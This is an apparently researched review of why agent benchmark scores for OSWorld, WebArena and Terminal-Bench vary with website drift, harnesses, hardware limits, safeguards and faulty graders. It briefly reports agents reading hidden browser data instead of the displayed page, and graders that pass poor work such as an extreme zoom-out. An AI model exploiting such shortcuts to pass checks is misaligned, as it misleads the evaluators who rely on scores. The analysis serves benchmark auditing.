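The best measurements of how much live websites change use Mind2Web, a 2023 set of 2,350 web tasks with saved copies of the pages. About a year after its release, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *WebCanvas*, tried 780 of the tasks on the real websites. They left out tasks with specific dates or times, so the tasks that failed did so because the sites had changed. They removed expired and unclear tasks and followed the remaining 542 for three months. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, later checked another sample of Mind2Web tasks while building Online-Mind2Web. *WebHarbor* (2026), a paper on a large set of website copies, gives a figure for WebVoyager.

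| Who checked | Tasks | Age of tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 780 from Mind2Web, without dated tasks | About a year | 12% expired |
| Pan and colleagues | The 542 they kept | Three months after the first check | 1.3% expired; the recorded route changed for another 2.0% |
| Xue and colleagues | 650 from Mind2Web | About two years | 47% invalid or with an outdated recorded route |
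| *WebHarbor* | WebVoyager | Nearly three years | 22% outdated |

At the three-month rate, about 5% of tasks would expire in a year, less than half the 12% that Pan and colleagues found in their first check. Chance could explain part of the difference, since the lower rate is based on only seven expired tasks. The 542 tasks had also just passed a check, which presumably removed the most fragile ones.

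The 47% includes tasks that an agent could still do by a different route, and the sample was not limited to tasks without dates, so the figure is not a rate of expiry. If 12% of tasks expired each year, about 23% would have expired after two years.

These rates give a rough estimate of how much drift could lower OSWorld scores. If 12% of its 36 live-data tasks broke each year and nobody repaired them, a perfect agent would lose about four tasks, or 1.2 points, a year. OSWorld's graders might make the loss larger, because a grader that depends on exact page structure can break while the task is still possible.

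Blocked access can make more tasks unusable than expiry does. In the experiments for *WebHarbor*, bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, so even a perfect agent could score only about 62%. Xue and colleagues had excluded websites with strong bot protection when they built the benchmark. *WebFovea* (2026), an attempt to make web agents more reliable, reports that 16 of 100 public tasks from another live benchmark were on sites its testers' network could not reach. For 13 tasks, the reference answer was out of date or used a different definition from the site's.

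A blocked task may still work from another network, so these percentages depend on the testers' connection as well as the benchmark. Pan and colleagues ran the same GPT-3.5 agent from three countries on 104 live tasks. It completed 16.5% of them from the United States, 8.65% from the United Kingdom and 21.2% from Singapore.

The American figure is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Switching from Chrome to Firefox in the United States also raised the score, to 20.2%, so the result from Singapore is not strong evidence of a location effect. The drop in the United Kingdom is about four standard deviations, or eight tasks, which is harder to attribute to chance.

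### Why test on live websites at all?

Copies of websites leave out much of the real web, where people want to use agents. Xue and colleagues argue that a full replica of a modern website is so hard to build that self-hosted benchmarks cover only a few sites. WebArena has a handful, whereas Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks span 136 sites. Saved pages are even more restrictive, because an agent can't follow a sensible link that nobody recorded.

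Real sites also contain awkward elements that simple copies rarely include. Akkil and colleagues list elaborate date pickers, pages that keep loading as the user scrolls, pop-up banners, and content embedded from other sites. *ClawBench* (2026) takes this argument further with tasks on 144 live platforms. Most of the tasks require the agent to change something on the site.

Some evidence suggests that results on saved pages don't carry over to live sites. Pan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with MindAct, a model trained on Mind2Web's saved pages, using 40 tasks. On the saved pages, MindAct chose the correct next step 44.3% of the time and GPT-4 28.4%. On the live sites, GPT-4 reached 41.1% of the required checkpoints and MindAct 25.5%. The reversal may partly reflect the scoring, because the saved-page test counts every departure from the recorded route as an error, even if it would have worked.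 That flaw is also a reason to prefer live sites.

It is unclear whether a live benchmark should count blocked pages as failures. One reason to count them is that a user whose agent can't get past a CAPTCHA doesn't get their hotel booked. But a site may block a test machine in a data centre and admit the same agent on the user's own laptop, so a score that includes such blocks is a poor guide to what that user would experience.

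Live sites are also a poor way to test whether agents cope with change. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that websites change slowly, so testers would have to repeat the experiment over a long period, and the correct answers might change in the meantime. *TimeWarp* also expects measures against bots to become stricter. Live sites are most useful for comparing agents run side by side, from the same place and on the same day, because drift then affects them more equally.

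### Keeping live tasks working

XLANG Lab kept most of OSWorld's live tasks and made them less likely to break. It routed traffic through proxies, which give the agent a different internet address, and replaced some sites with similar ones that had weaker bot protection. For example, it replaced the ticket seller SeatGeek with Ticketek. Some graders now accept a page whose address is close to the expected one, and task files label tasks whose environment may change. For reservations, the lab extended the booking period from four months to at least eight.

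Each of these repairs has a drawback. A proxy adds another company's service to the test. A different ticket site has different menus, which may make the task easier or harder. Looser matching accepts a new address format but can also accept a wrong page.

Akkil and colleagues use templates for dates. Their version of the Bali task asks for a hotel from 20 to 24 days after the test date, so the agent always searches about the same distance ahead. Hotel prices and availability still differ from one test to the next.

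Other teams look for broken tasks before an agent runs into them. The software for *PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark of personalised web tasks, first replays recorded clicks on the live site without calling a language model. It keeps a task if at least three replays reach their recorded final pages. Otherwise, a capable model receives the task and the correct answer and tries to complete it. The team tries to repair tasks that fail both checks. A replay can still miss an outdated answer, because the contents of the final page may have changed. *WebFovea* recommends storing a dated screenshot with each reference answer, which would make such cases easier to recognise.

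Maintenance also takes people's time. Pan and colleagues repaired or removed 18 tasks in three months, and each took about half as much human work as annotating a task.

Benchmark designers can also write tasks that depend less on any one site. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) sets broad research questions, lets the agent choose its sources, and has another agent judge the answer, which may legitimately change over time. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) takes a similar approach with its KNOWS benchmark. The KNOWS graders still rely on 23 web addresses and on answers taken from websites in 20 tasks, which the team has promised to check by hand periodically. A site redesign is less likely to break these tasks, but they don't test whether an agent can operate a particular website.

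*ScaleCUA* (2025), a project that trains open computer-use models, used WebArena and similar benchmarks instead of live sites. The paper argues that periodic updates to live tasks make comparisons unfair. It also reports that researchers outside the United States, particularly in China, had trouble reaching American sites, and that results differed between VPN providers.

### What do self-hosted copies give up?

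Testers who host their own copies of websites control both the pages and the data behind them. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) describes 31 self-hosted sites, including stand-ins for Gmail, Slack and online banking. Before a task, the setup loads a file that specifies every message, account and balance on the site. The agent uses the site through a browser, and the grader then reads the final data directly. Each agent has its own copy of the data, so several can work at once without interfering. Most sites have invented names, such as MailHub, partly so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't end up on the real Gmail.

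Test designers can still make a copy change during a task. In ten OSWorld 2.0 tasks, new information arrives while the agent is working, such as a chat message that raises a budget limit. Office workers also have to deal with information that arrives partway through a job, and in a copy, testers can repeat the same change in every run.

The main drawback of using copies is that they are less realistic, and good ones take a lot of work to build. In a pilot study of 26 sites built by coding agents, *WebHarbor* reports visual defects in 13, such as pictures that did not match their descriptions, and broken or shallow interactions in 14. The coding agents often overlooked these faults, but human reviewers found them easily. The finished collection has 153 sites and took 57 contributors about five months. Each site went through two or three rounds of review, of one to two hours each.

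A copy can also make a task too easy. If a copied shop contains only the product that the task asks for, the agent doesn't have to tell it apart from similar ones. WebHarbor therefore includes plausible alternatives. A small model trained on its copies performed about as well on live-web benchmarks as leading open agents. Skills learned on good copies can evidently carry over to real websites, but a score on a copy may not predict the score on the original.

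Agents may also learn the quirks of the copied websites, a risk that OSWorld 2.0 acknowledges. In its tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each read hidden browser data on 14 of the 108 tasks instead of relying on what the page displayed. Real websites have hidden data too, but a method that works on one copy may work on others built from the same template.

*ClawBench* describes the choice between live and copied sites as a trade-off between realism and reproducibility. *WebForge* (2026), which proposes a way to build test sites automatically, adds scale as a third aim and argues that no existing benchmark does well on all three. The WebHarbor project has 153 sites, far more than WebArena, but the extra coverage required months of human review.

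### Frozen machines and generated tasks

Even when a benchmark uses copies of websites, its desktop software and test code can change. Each OSWorld 2.0 release therefore has a manifest that fixes the versions of the tasks, websites, test code and machine images, and the team compares scores only within a release. But frozen software becomes outdated, so after a few years the agent may be working with menus that most users no longer see. Outside websites can also change even when the machine is frozen.

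AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark that Rawles and colleagues released in 2024, controls the phone's starting state but varies the tasks. Each of its 116 tasks is a template that the software fills in with random details, such as names or times. The software then prepares the phone to match and checks its state afterwards. Varying the details makes it harder for an agent to succeed by memorising one answer. But different details can make a task easier or harder, and Rawles and colleagues found that they could affect performance significantly. To repeat a result exactly, testers must reuse the same random choices.

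### What still comes from outside

OSWorld 2.0 depends on outside services, although *ClawBench* credits self-hosted benchmarks with perfect reproducibility. Agents in OSWorld 2.0 can search and browse the open web, and all their web traffic passes through a residential proxy, which makes it appear to come from a home connection. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic hosts, judges the requirements that fixed rules can't check and plays the user when an agent asks a question. Testers will need another model if Anthropic withdraws it.

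OSWorld 2.0 compared four possible judges with human graders on 20 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the humans on 98.5% of the checkpoints, and the other three agreed on 93.0% to 94.9%. Model judgments account for only 11.53% of the total score. If a new judge got 7% of that part wrong, always in the same direction, the average partial score would move by about 0.8 points. Binary completion is more sensitive, because one wrong judgment can turn a completed task into a failure.

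## How much of a score comes from the harness, the hardware and the budget?

Even if a benchmark's tasks and websites never changed, its scores would still depend on settings the tester chooses. These include the harness, the machines that run the environment, and the limits on steps, time and text. Changing such settings has moved one model's score by as much as 29 points.

### One model, two OSWorld scores

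In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported an OSWorld score of 79.6% for the model. In June, the *System Card* (2026) for two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reported 85.4% for Mythos Preview. Both figures average five runs with at most 100 steps per task.

Anthropic had changed its harness in two ways. It fixed a bug in the zoom tool, which lets the model enlarge part of the screen. The bug appeared when the model combined zooming with several actions in one turn. Anthropic also raised the limit on what the model could write in a single turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. A low limit can cut off a model's reasoning before it has chosen an action. Anthropic doesn't report a score with only one of the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

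The 5.8-point rise amounts to about 21 of the 361 tasks and is unlikely to be due to chance. Bjarnason and colleagues found that single runs of coding agents vary with a median standard deviation of 1.5 points. If single runs vary as much here, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of just under one point.

On the revised harness, Mythos Preview scored 85.4% and Mythos 5 scored 85.0%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview's April score of 79.6%, from before the revision, would instead show a gain of 5.4 points.

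Comparisons with other companies' models change even more. Anthropic's June table, which takes rival models' scores from their developers or public leaderboards, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 78.7%. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 0.9 points with its old score and by 6.7 with its new one, although neither model changed. OpenAI's harness may have faults of its own that nobody has found.

The bug fix removed a measurement error. The higher token limit let the model use more tokens on a task, so the new score partly measures something different from the old one. Anthropic had already applied both changes to its earlier models in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, where it concluded that it had been "underreporting OSWorld performance across our model families."

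### The same model in rival harnesses

Harness effects can be much larger when a model moves to a harness built for another model. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) reprints the official results of WeaveBench, a benchmark of 114 tasks that require agents to work across different kinds of interface. WeaveBench's testers ran Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the same four harnesses.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
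|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (from Anthropic) | 41.2% | 14.9% |
| Codex CLI (from OpenAI) | 13.2% | 35.1% |
| OpenClaw | 35.1% | 33.3% |
| Hermes Agent | 28.1% | 31.6% |

Each model did best in its own developer's harness and worst in the rival's, perhaps because the companies train their models on the tools and action formats their own harnesses use. In the two harnesses that neither company made, the models were only two and four tasks apart, and a different model led in each. A common harness is therefore not necessarily neutral. A tester who picked Claude Code would have reported a 26-point lead for Claude, and one who picked Codex CLI a 22-point lead for GPT-5.5.

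The harness seems to affect whether a model finishes a task more than how much progress it makes. Claude Opus 4.7's completion rate was 13 points lower in Hermes Agent than in Claude Code, but its mean score, which includes partial credit, fell only from 0.532 to 0.516.

Ma and colleagues built a harness intended to help agents finish their tasks. It divides the work among three roles, which may all use the same model. A manager, which can't touch the computer, keeps a record of what has been done and sets one subtask at a time. An executor carries out each subtask, starting with an empty history. An auditor then inspects the result but can't change it, and the manager marks a requirement as complete only if the auditor's evidence supports that.

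This three-role setup raised the WeaveBench score of Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus from 51.8% in plain Claude Code to 80.7%. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 69.7% to 77.2%. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, since three roles need more model calls than one.

Two of the paper's other comparisons are less reliable. On WeaveBench, Qwen scored 51.8% in Claude Code, above the official 41.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 in the same harness. But Ma and colleagues gave their agents administrator rights on the virtual machine, while the official runs used an ordinary account, and they warn that the two sets of results aren't matched. On OSWorld 2.0, Qwen's score rose from 2.8% to 8.3%, or from three tasks to nine. The lower score comes from an XLANG Lab run with Qwen's reasoning switched off and one action per turn. The new harness could switch between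 the screen and the command line, but it was only one of several things that changed between the runs.

The gap between Anthropic's two scores for Claude Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 also has several causes. The model scored 74.6% on the public leaderboard in a harness called Terminus-2, and 82.7% when Anthropic ran it in another harness, mini-SWE-agent, on its own cloud machines. Anthropic switched because Terminus-2 times out more often. At one of the higher reasoning settings, Terminus-2 had 2.7 times as many timeouts because of the way it waits for commands to finish.

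Claude Opus 4.7 scored 52.8% on the public leaderboard for Toolathlon, a set of 108 office and business tasks that agents do by calling software tools, without using a screen. It scored 59.3% in Anthropic's version, which froze the financial data and software that the tasks rely on. Anthropic estimates that this change added about three points. The other 3.5 points or so include the effect of more reasoning, since the leaderboard used the default reasoning setting and Anthropic used the maximum.

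### Several actions in one turn

Some harnesses let the model send several actions in one turn, such as clicking a field, typing a date and pressing Enter, before the next screenshot. For *OSWORLD 2.0*, XLANG Lab ran two Claude models with and without this batching.

| Model | Actions per turn | Completed | Partial score | Turns per task | Tool calls per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
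| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | 191 | $76 |
| | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | 482 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | 318 | $36 |
| | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | 597 | $34 |

When they could batch tool calls, both models made at least about twice as many calls in roughly half as many turns, at slightly lower cost. The limit was 500 turns with or without batching, but Claude Opus 4.8 averaged almost five calls per turn when it could batch them. Testers who report "500 steps" without mentioning batching therefore leave out how much the agent could do within that limit.

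With batching, the agent takes several actions based on one screenshot, so if the first click opens an unexpected dialog, the remaining actions may go to the wrong place. But batching also reduces the number of turns, which gives the interface fewer chances to change while the model generates its next response.

One run in each mode is only weak evidence that batching raises completion. Opus 4.7 gained 4.3 points, or about five tasks, and Opus 4.8 gained 2.1 points, or about two. If 20 of the 108 tasks were flaky, each with an even chance of success, the rerun-noise formula would give a standard deviation of 2.1 points between runs, and about 2.9 points for the difference between two single runs. Opus 4.8's gain is smaller than 2.9 points, and Opus 4.7's is only one and a half times as large. Both models improved, which is mildly encouraging, but Opus 4.7's partial score fell slightly.

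GPT-5.5 always batches its calls, so the fair comparison is with the Claude models in batched mode. There it completed 13.0% of the tasks.

### When does a bigger budget help?

When XLANG Lab tested models on the repaired OSWorld in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored between 9.1% and 23.0%, depending on how many steps it could take. The older GPT-4o scored about 5%, so the choice of step budget could change o3's lead from about four points to about 18.

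GPT-5.5 hardly gained from more steps on OSWorld 2.0. Its completion rate was close to 14% with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. Even at the highest limit, it averaged only 95 turns per task, so it must usually have stopped by itself well before reaching the limit. A larger budget can't help an agent that has already declared the task finished, even wrongly. Claude Opus 4.7, which averaged 318 turns with single actions, would presumably have lost more from a limit of 150.

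A low budget penalises slow, persistent agents more than quick ones. To find out whether a limit matters, testers can count the attempts that reached it. If almost none did, raising the limit should change the score little, but if many did, the score measures the agent's speed as well as its ability.

Limits on output length can have the same effect. XLANG Lab capped output at 16,000 tokens for most models in OSWorld 2.0. By then, Anthropic had raised the same limit in its own OSWorld harness. If the cap cut off some of the Claude models' reasoning, their OSWorld 2.0 scores may be too low, but nobody has published a run that would show by how much.

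Some benchmarks limit time instead of steps, so a slow connection to the model or slow text generation can lower the score by leaving fewer turns. Terminal-Bench 2.0 sets a time limit for each of its 89 tasks. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% under the standard limits and 92.1% after Anthropic raised them to four hours, roughly four times the original. GPT-5.4's score rose from 68.3% to 75.3%.

Longer limits may not explain all of these gains, because Anthropic also used corrected versions of some tasks. But the two models gained about ten and seven points, so the conditions also changed the gap between them. Anthropic argues that tight time limits can hide real improvements behind differences in speed. The counterargument is that speed matters to users, who may not want to wait four hours. Scores under either limit are legitimate if the tester states which limit applied.

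### What happens when a task runs out of memory?

The most careful experiment on hardware, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), used Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has no desktop. It began when Anthropic found that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability.

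Each task ran in a container, a sealed-off compartment on a server. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task, but a container has two settings for each resource: the guaranteed allocation, which the server reserves in advance, and the kill limit, the amount at which the server shuts the container down.

Anthropic had set both the reserved amount and the maximum to the recommended figure. For a four-gigabyte task, the server reserved four gigabytes and killed the container if it used more, even for a moment. The official leaderboard ran on a service that let containers briefly exceed the recommended figure, so the two testers' agents ran under different limits even though both testers followed the same recommendation.

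Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, keeping the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same. The strictest setting used the recommended figure for both the allocation and the kill limit, and the most generous had no upper limit. The table gives the results Anthropic reports for three of the six settings.

| Resource limit | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Effect on the score |
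|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | Starting point |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | Up 6 points (p < 0.01) |

The *p* values give the probability of a difference at least that large if the limits had no effect. Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, prevented crashes but raised the score little. Anthropic found that most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway.

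Beyond the threefold mark, the extra resources made the tasks easier. Infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost four. Preventing crashes could explain at most 1.6 points of that rise, even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded. The rest must have come from agents using the extra resources to install large software packages, start demanding programs, and run test suites that need a lot of memory.

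One task requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing the usual Python packages for data science. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's built-in tools and succeed within the limit. A model that tends to write lightweight solutions could therefore score above other models under strict limits and below them under generous ones.

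The effect was in the same direction for other Anthropic models, though its size varied. Anthropic has not tested it rigorously on other companies' models. In a second experiment, Anthropic varied the memory for 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. With five times the baseline memory, the score was only 1.54 points higher. One would expect a smaller effect here, because repairing a bug in existing code usually takes less memory than compiling a large program.

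Anthropic recommends that benchmark designers specify both the guaranteed allocation and the kill limit for each task. The gap between them should be wide enough to prevent accidental crashes and narrow enough that scores at the two settings differ by no more than chance would explain. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the recommended amount met both conditions. Other benchmarks would need their own experiments to find the right multiple.

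We can't assume these figures apply to desktop benchmarks, because an OSWorld agent has a whole virtual machine and many of its tasks are small edits to documents. XLANG Lab complains of "seemingly absurd situations where machine performance correlates with evaluation results," but doesn't say how large the effect is. The more likely problem on desktop benchmarks is that slow machines cause timing problems.

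### Is a three-point lead worth anything?

Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than three points unless the testers have documented and matched their settings. It notes that scores on Terminal-Bench differed by just under two points across the moderate range of resource settings, and that ordinary statistical uncertainty adds another one or two. Together these could put equally good models about three points apart.

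Two runs of GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 fit that estimate. The benchmark's maintainers and Anthropic both used mini-SWE-agent and the same reasoning setting, but the maintainers got 81% and Anthropic got 83%. The gap could be due to chance, or to differences in hardware or response times. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but it has not measured this. It suggests running a test at several times of day and on several days.

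The three-point figure is a rule of thumb that covers differences in resources more than differences in harness. The revised harness alone changed Mythos Preview's score by 5.8 points, so when two companies each use their own harness, a five-point lead can also come from the harnesses rather than the agents. But a two-point lead can be real if one tester ran both agents many times on the same machines with the same limits.

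### When the safeguards end the attempt

An agent can also lose points because a safety system stops it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. When the safeguards detect a forbidden topic, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the safeguards interrupted 20.9% of Fable's attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished them. Fable scored 84.3% and Mythos 88.0%. If Anthropic had counted the interrupted attempts as failures, Fable could have scored at most 79.1%. On OSWorld, Fable and Mythos both scored 85.0%, so the safeguards evidently made little difference there.

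At a September 2026 seminar on *OSWORLD 2.0*, Francesca Vera of the data company Snorkel AI cited a note in which Anthropic reported that Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, had scored zero on certain tasks because of their safeguards. Each such task that an agent could otherwise have completed lowers its completion rate by 0.9 percentage points.

A refusal is a failure for a customer who wants the work done, whatever the reason, but it is closer to a missing result for a researcher studying what the model can do. Leaving out the refused tasks can also bias the score, since the remaining ones may be easier or harder than average. The most useful report states how many tasks the model refused, how the tester scored them, and which other model, if any, took over.

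### What a tester must state for others to repeat the run

*OSWORLD 2.0* gives an unusually full account of its settings, which can serve as a starting list.

| Setting | What XLANG Lab states |
|---|---|
| Benchmark release | v2026.06.24 |
| Reasoning effort | The highest level for Claude and GPT-5.5; switched on for Kimi 2.6 and MiniMax M3, off for Qwen 3.7-Plus |
| What the model sees | Screenshots |
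| How it acts | Anthropic's computer-use tool for Claude, Python mouse and keyboard commands for the others; one or several calls per turn |
| Budget | 500 turns; 16,000 output tokens, or 8,000 for MiniMax M3 |
| Timing | A three-second pause after each action |
| Machines | Amazon t3.2xlarge by default, larger types when needed, in one named region |
| Network | All web traffic through a residential proxy |
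| Grading model and simulated user | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

Testers should replace "larger types when needed" with a list of which machine each task used. They should also give the exact model version, the number of runs and their spread, any time limits, the agent's permissions on the machine, and how they handled refusals and infrastructure errors. If tasks run in containers, testers should report both the guaranteed resources and the limit at which a container is killed.

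Many published scores come with much less information. The company Steel lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 82.0% on its leaderboard for the benchmark by Xie and colleagues, and notes that the step budget, number of runs and harness settings are not stated. Yutori's copy of the official results table is more detailed. It has columns for the number of runs and their spread, the step limit, the use of the accessibility tree and coding actions, and whether the agent made several attempts, but none for reasoning effort, token limits or machine type.

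Even a careful description can omit a setting that turns out to matter. Anthropic's April entry for Mythos Preview on OSWorld gave the screen resolution, the step limit and the number of runs, but not the token limit, which Anthropic later raised. No list of settings would have revealed the fault in the zoom tool, because Anthropic didn't know about it. Outsiders would need the harness code and the recorded runs to find a bug like that.

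## Are the tasks and their graders correct?

Most benchmark developers publish their tasks and graders, so outsiders can check these more easily than a company's harness. People who check them usually find errors. Rerunning the benchmark doesn't reveal these errors, because they recur in every run.

### Four kinds of error

When an instruction is ambiguous, the agent has to guess which result will pass. One OSWorld task tells the agent to align the first text box on three slides to the right, centre and left respectively. That could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. Two of the slides also group several boxes together, so "first textbox" might mean the top box or the whole group. To pass, the agent must align only the text in the top box. Of Epoch AI's two reviewers, one thought the task was fatally ambiguous, and the other thought the intended reading was the best guess.

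An agent that does the work correctly will fail if the reference answer is wrong. In the spreadsheet task described earlier, an agent could pass only by repeating the task writer's apparent mistake.

Some graders accept one correct answer but reject other valid ones. In one task, the agent must find rental cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month. The grader requires a time of noon on both days, although the instruction doesn't mention a time. An agent that keeps the website's default times will pass only if they are noon.

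These errors all lower scores, but a grader that accepts bad work raises scores. In another OSWorld task, a spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom and the user wants to zoom out a little. The grader accepts any reduction, so an agent that zooms out to an impractical 10% passes.

### How many OSWorld tasks are faulty?

Epoch AI judged that about 10% of OSWorld tasks, or about 36, have errors serious enough to make them invalid. One reviewer examined all 361 tasks, and a second reviewer checked a random sample. Most of the published percentages reflect how often the two agreed, so they are probably somewhat conservative. Epoch AI considers the error rate normal for an AI benchmark.

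Some of these tasks have no clearly correct reading. One refers to the "IMDB Top 30 list", and the reviewers couldn't tell which list that was. In another, a user complains that Chrome always opens an unwanted site and asks, "What should I do?" An agent that takes the question literally and gives advice will fail, because the grader checks for a change on the computer.

Whether a task is ambiguous is partly a matter of opinion, and Epoch AI gives no exact figure, but it often found that interpreting the instruction was by far the hardest part of a task. It reasons that at most 28% of tasks are ambiguous, since students completed 72% in the original study. The true share could be higher, because a student could have passed an ambiguous task by guessing correctly.

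The reviewers also noticed that people who knew more about the usual conventions for slides, images or code were less likely to call a task fatally ambiguous. Ambiguous tasks therefore partly test knowledge of those conventions. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues clarified the instructions, GPT-5's average success rate rose by 10.5 points.

The 10% remained after a large repair. XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before releasing OSWorld in 2024, but users later reported about 300 problems, which took about ten people about two months to fix. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) that website changes alone had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. XLANG Lab concluded that reliable grading takes more human work than it had imagined.

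The lab changed instructions only when it had to, to keep new scores close to old ones. In one task, the agent must double-space the first two paragraphs of a document that has an empty line between them. The lab decided that the agent could double-space the empty line or leave it alone. Another task was to change the background of VS Code, a code editor. The lab had marked it as impossible, but agents found an extension that could do it. Some instructions now restrict the agent to built-in features, which rules out such solutions.

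Epoch AI differs on one point, saying that the July 2025 release changed most of the instructions as well as the graders. It also says that another 10% of instructions have changed since. Each task file holds both the instruction and the grader's settings, so the difference could arise if Epoch AI counted every changed file as a changed instruction. Either way, some of the rise in OSWorld scores since 2024 comes from repairs to the test.

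A later audit, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the repaired OSWorld graders still reject a fair amount of good work. It reviewed 57 runs that the graders had marked as failures. In eight of them, the agent had completed the task in a way the grader didn't recognise. Two more runs failed because the tasks were broken. One task involves the computer's battery percentage, but the virtual machine has no battery.

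Wrong verdicts therefore made up 17.5% of these failures, though with only 57 runs the true share could be from about 10% to 29%. At the 17.5% rate, wrong verdicts would lower the score of an agent that gets 60% by seven percentage points. The share will probably rise as agents improve, because they will make fewer real mistakes while faulty tasks will still cause failures.

The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't show how often OSWorld passes incorrect work. The reviewers' judgments also varied. Dong and colleagues had two language models review 150 failures from five benchmarks, then had two groups of people review 104 of them, including every case where the models disagreed. Among those 104, one model considered 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, and one human group considered 20.2% wrong.

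### WebArena's graders err in both directions

WebArena's graders accept some bad work as well as rejecting good work. Zhu and colleagues examined WebArena and nine other benchmarks when they wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers tasks, grading and reporting. Seven of the ten had flawed tasks, seven had flawed grading, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena overstates agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. Many of its graders only check whether the expected words appear in the answer, so an agent can add irrelevant information and still pass. On tasks with no valid answer, the grading model accepts an empty reply.

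A human review found larger errors in the other direction, with the grader marking successes as failures. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on a 165-task subset of WebArena under four settings and checked each recorded failure against the website's state, the screenshots and the agent's final answer. In each setting, the grader had missed 9 to 14 successes, and counting them raised the score by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Often the agent had given a correct answer in the wrong format or made a correct change that the grader overlooked. The corrected scores may be too high, because the review didn't check the recorded successes.

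Many of WebArena's tasks need repair. *WebChoreArena* (2025), which introduces a harder set of web tasks, reports that a review of 229 WebArena tasks found annotation errors, including ambiguous descriptions, in 75 and grading problems in another 59. These 134 tasks mean that at least 16.5% of WebArena's 812 tasks have problems.

*WebArena Verified* checked all 812 WebArena tasks and released a repaired version. One original task asks for the "full address" of every US international airport within a 60-kilometre drive of Niagara Falls. ServiceNow's *Data Schema Changes*, part of the documentation for the repaired version, quotes an agent that answered in a full sentence with the street, town and county. The repaired task specifies three fields: name, state and zip code. That answer would still fail, because it lists one airport and the reference answer has two.

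The repaired version also records the requests that the browser sends to the website, so the grader can check whether the agent changed something. Agents must state whether they think they succeeded, so an agent that happens to be on the right page when its turns run out no longer passes. For the one agent the developers tested, these repairs reduced the number of wrongly rejected results by about 11%.

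Some agent developers instead repair the benchmark themselves. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a computer-use agent, describes using a different grading method for WebArena and correcting wrong numbers and names in its tasks. Such corrections may well be right, but they make the agent's score hard to compare with scores from the original benchmark or from another team's repaired version.

### Do grading errors change the ranking?

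Grading errors can change every agent's score without changing their order. Let *p* be the share of tasks an agent really completes, β the share of correct work that the grader rejects, and α the share of bad work that it accepts. Then

reported score = *p*(1 − β) + (1 − *p*)α

If the grader's error rates, α and β, are the same for two agents, the difference between their reported scores is the true difference multiplied by (1 − α − β). Suppose two agents really complete 80% and 70% of the tasks, and the grader rejects 10% of correct work and accepts 2% of bad work. They will score 72.4% and 63.6%. Both scores are too low, and the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 8.8, but the agents are still ranked correctly.

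A grader can reverse the ranking of two agents if it rejects a larger share of one agent's correct work than the other's. Suppose one agent completes 80% of the tasks but often works in ways the task writers didn't foresee, so the grader rejects 15% of its correct work. It will score 68%. If a second agent completes 75% of the tasks and the grader rejects 5% of its correct work, it will score 71%.

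In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks (31%) in version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark. They released the repaired tasks as version 2.1 and compared the scores of 19 agents on the two versions. Scores rose by as much as 12 points.

Terminal-Bench (2026), the maintainers' announcement of the new version, attributes the faults in nine tasks to changes in outside software or data since the earlier version's release. Eight tasks didn't provide enough computing resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Others had tests that didn't match the instructions. For example, one task asked for a PostgreSQL query but tested it as Spark SQL, a different dialect. After the repair, the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness rose the most, and every task was solved by at least one agent.

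The ranking changed little, with a Spearman correlation of 0.958 between the two versions. This statistic compares two rankings of the same *n* agents:

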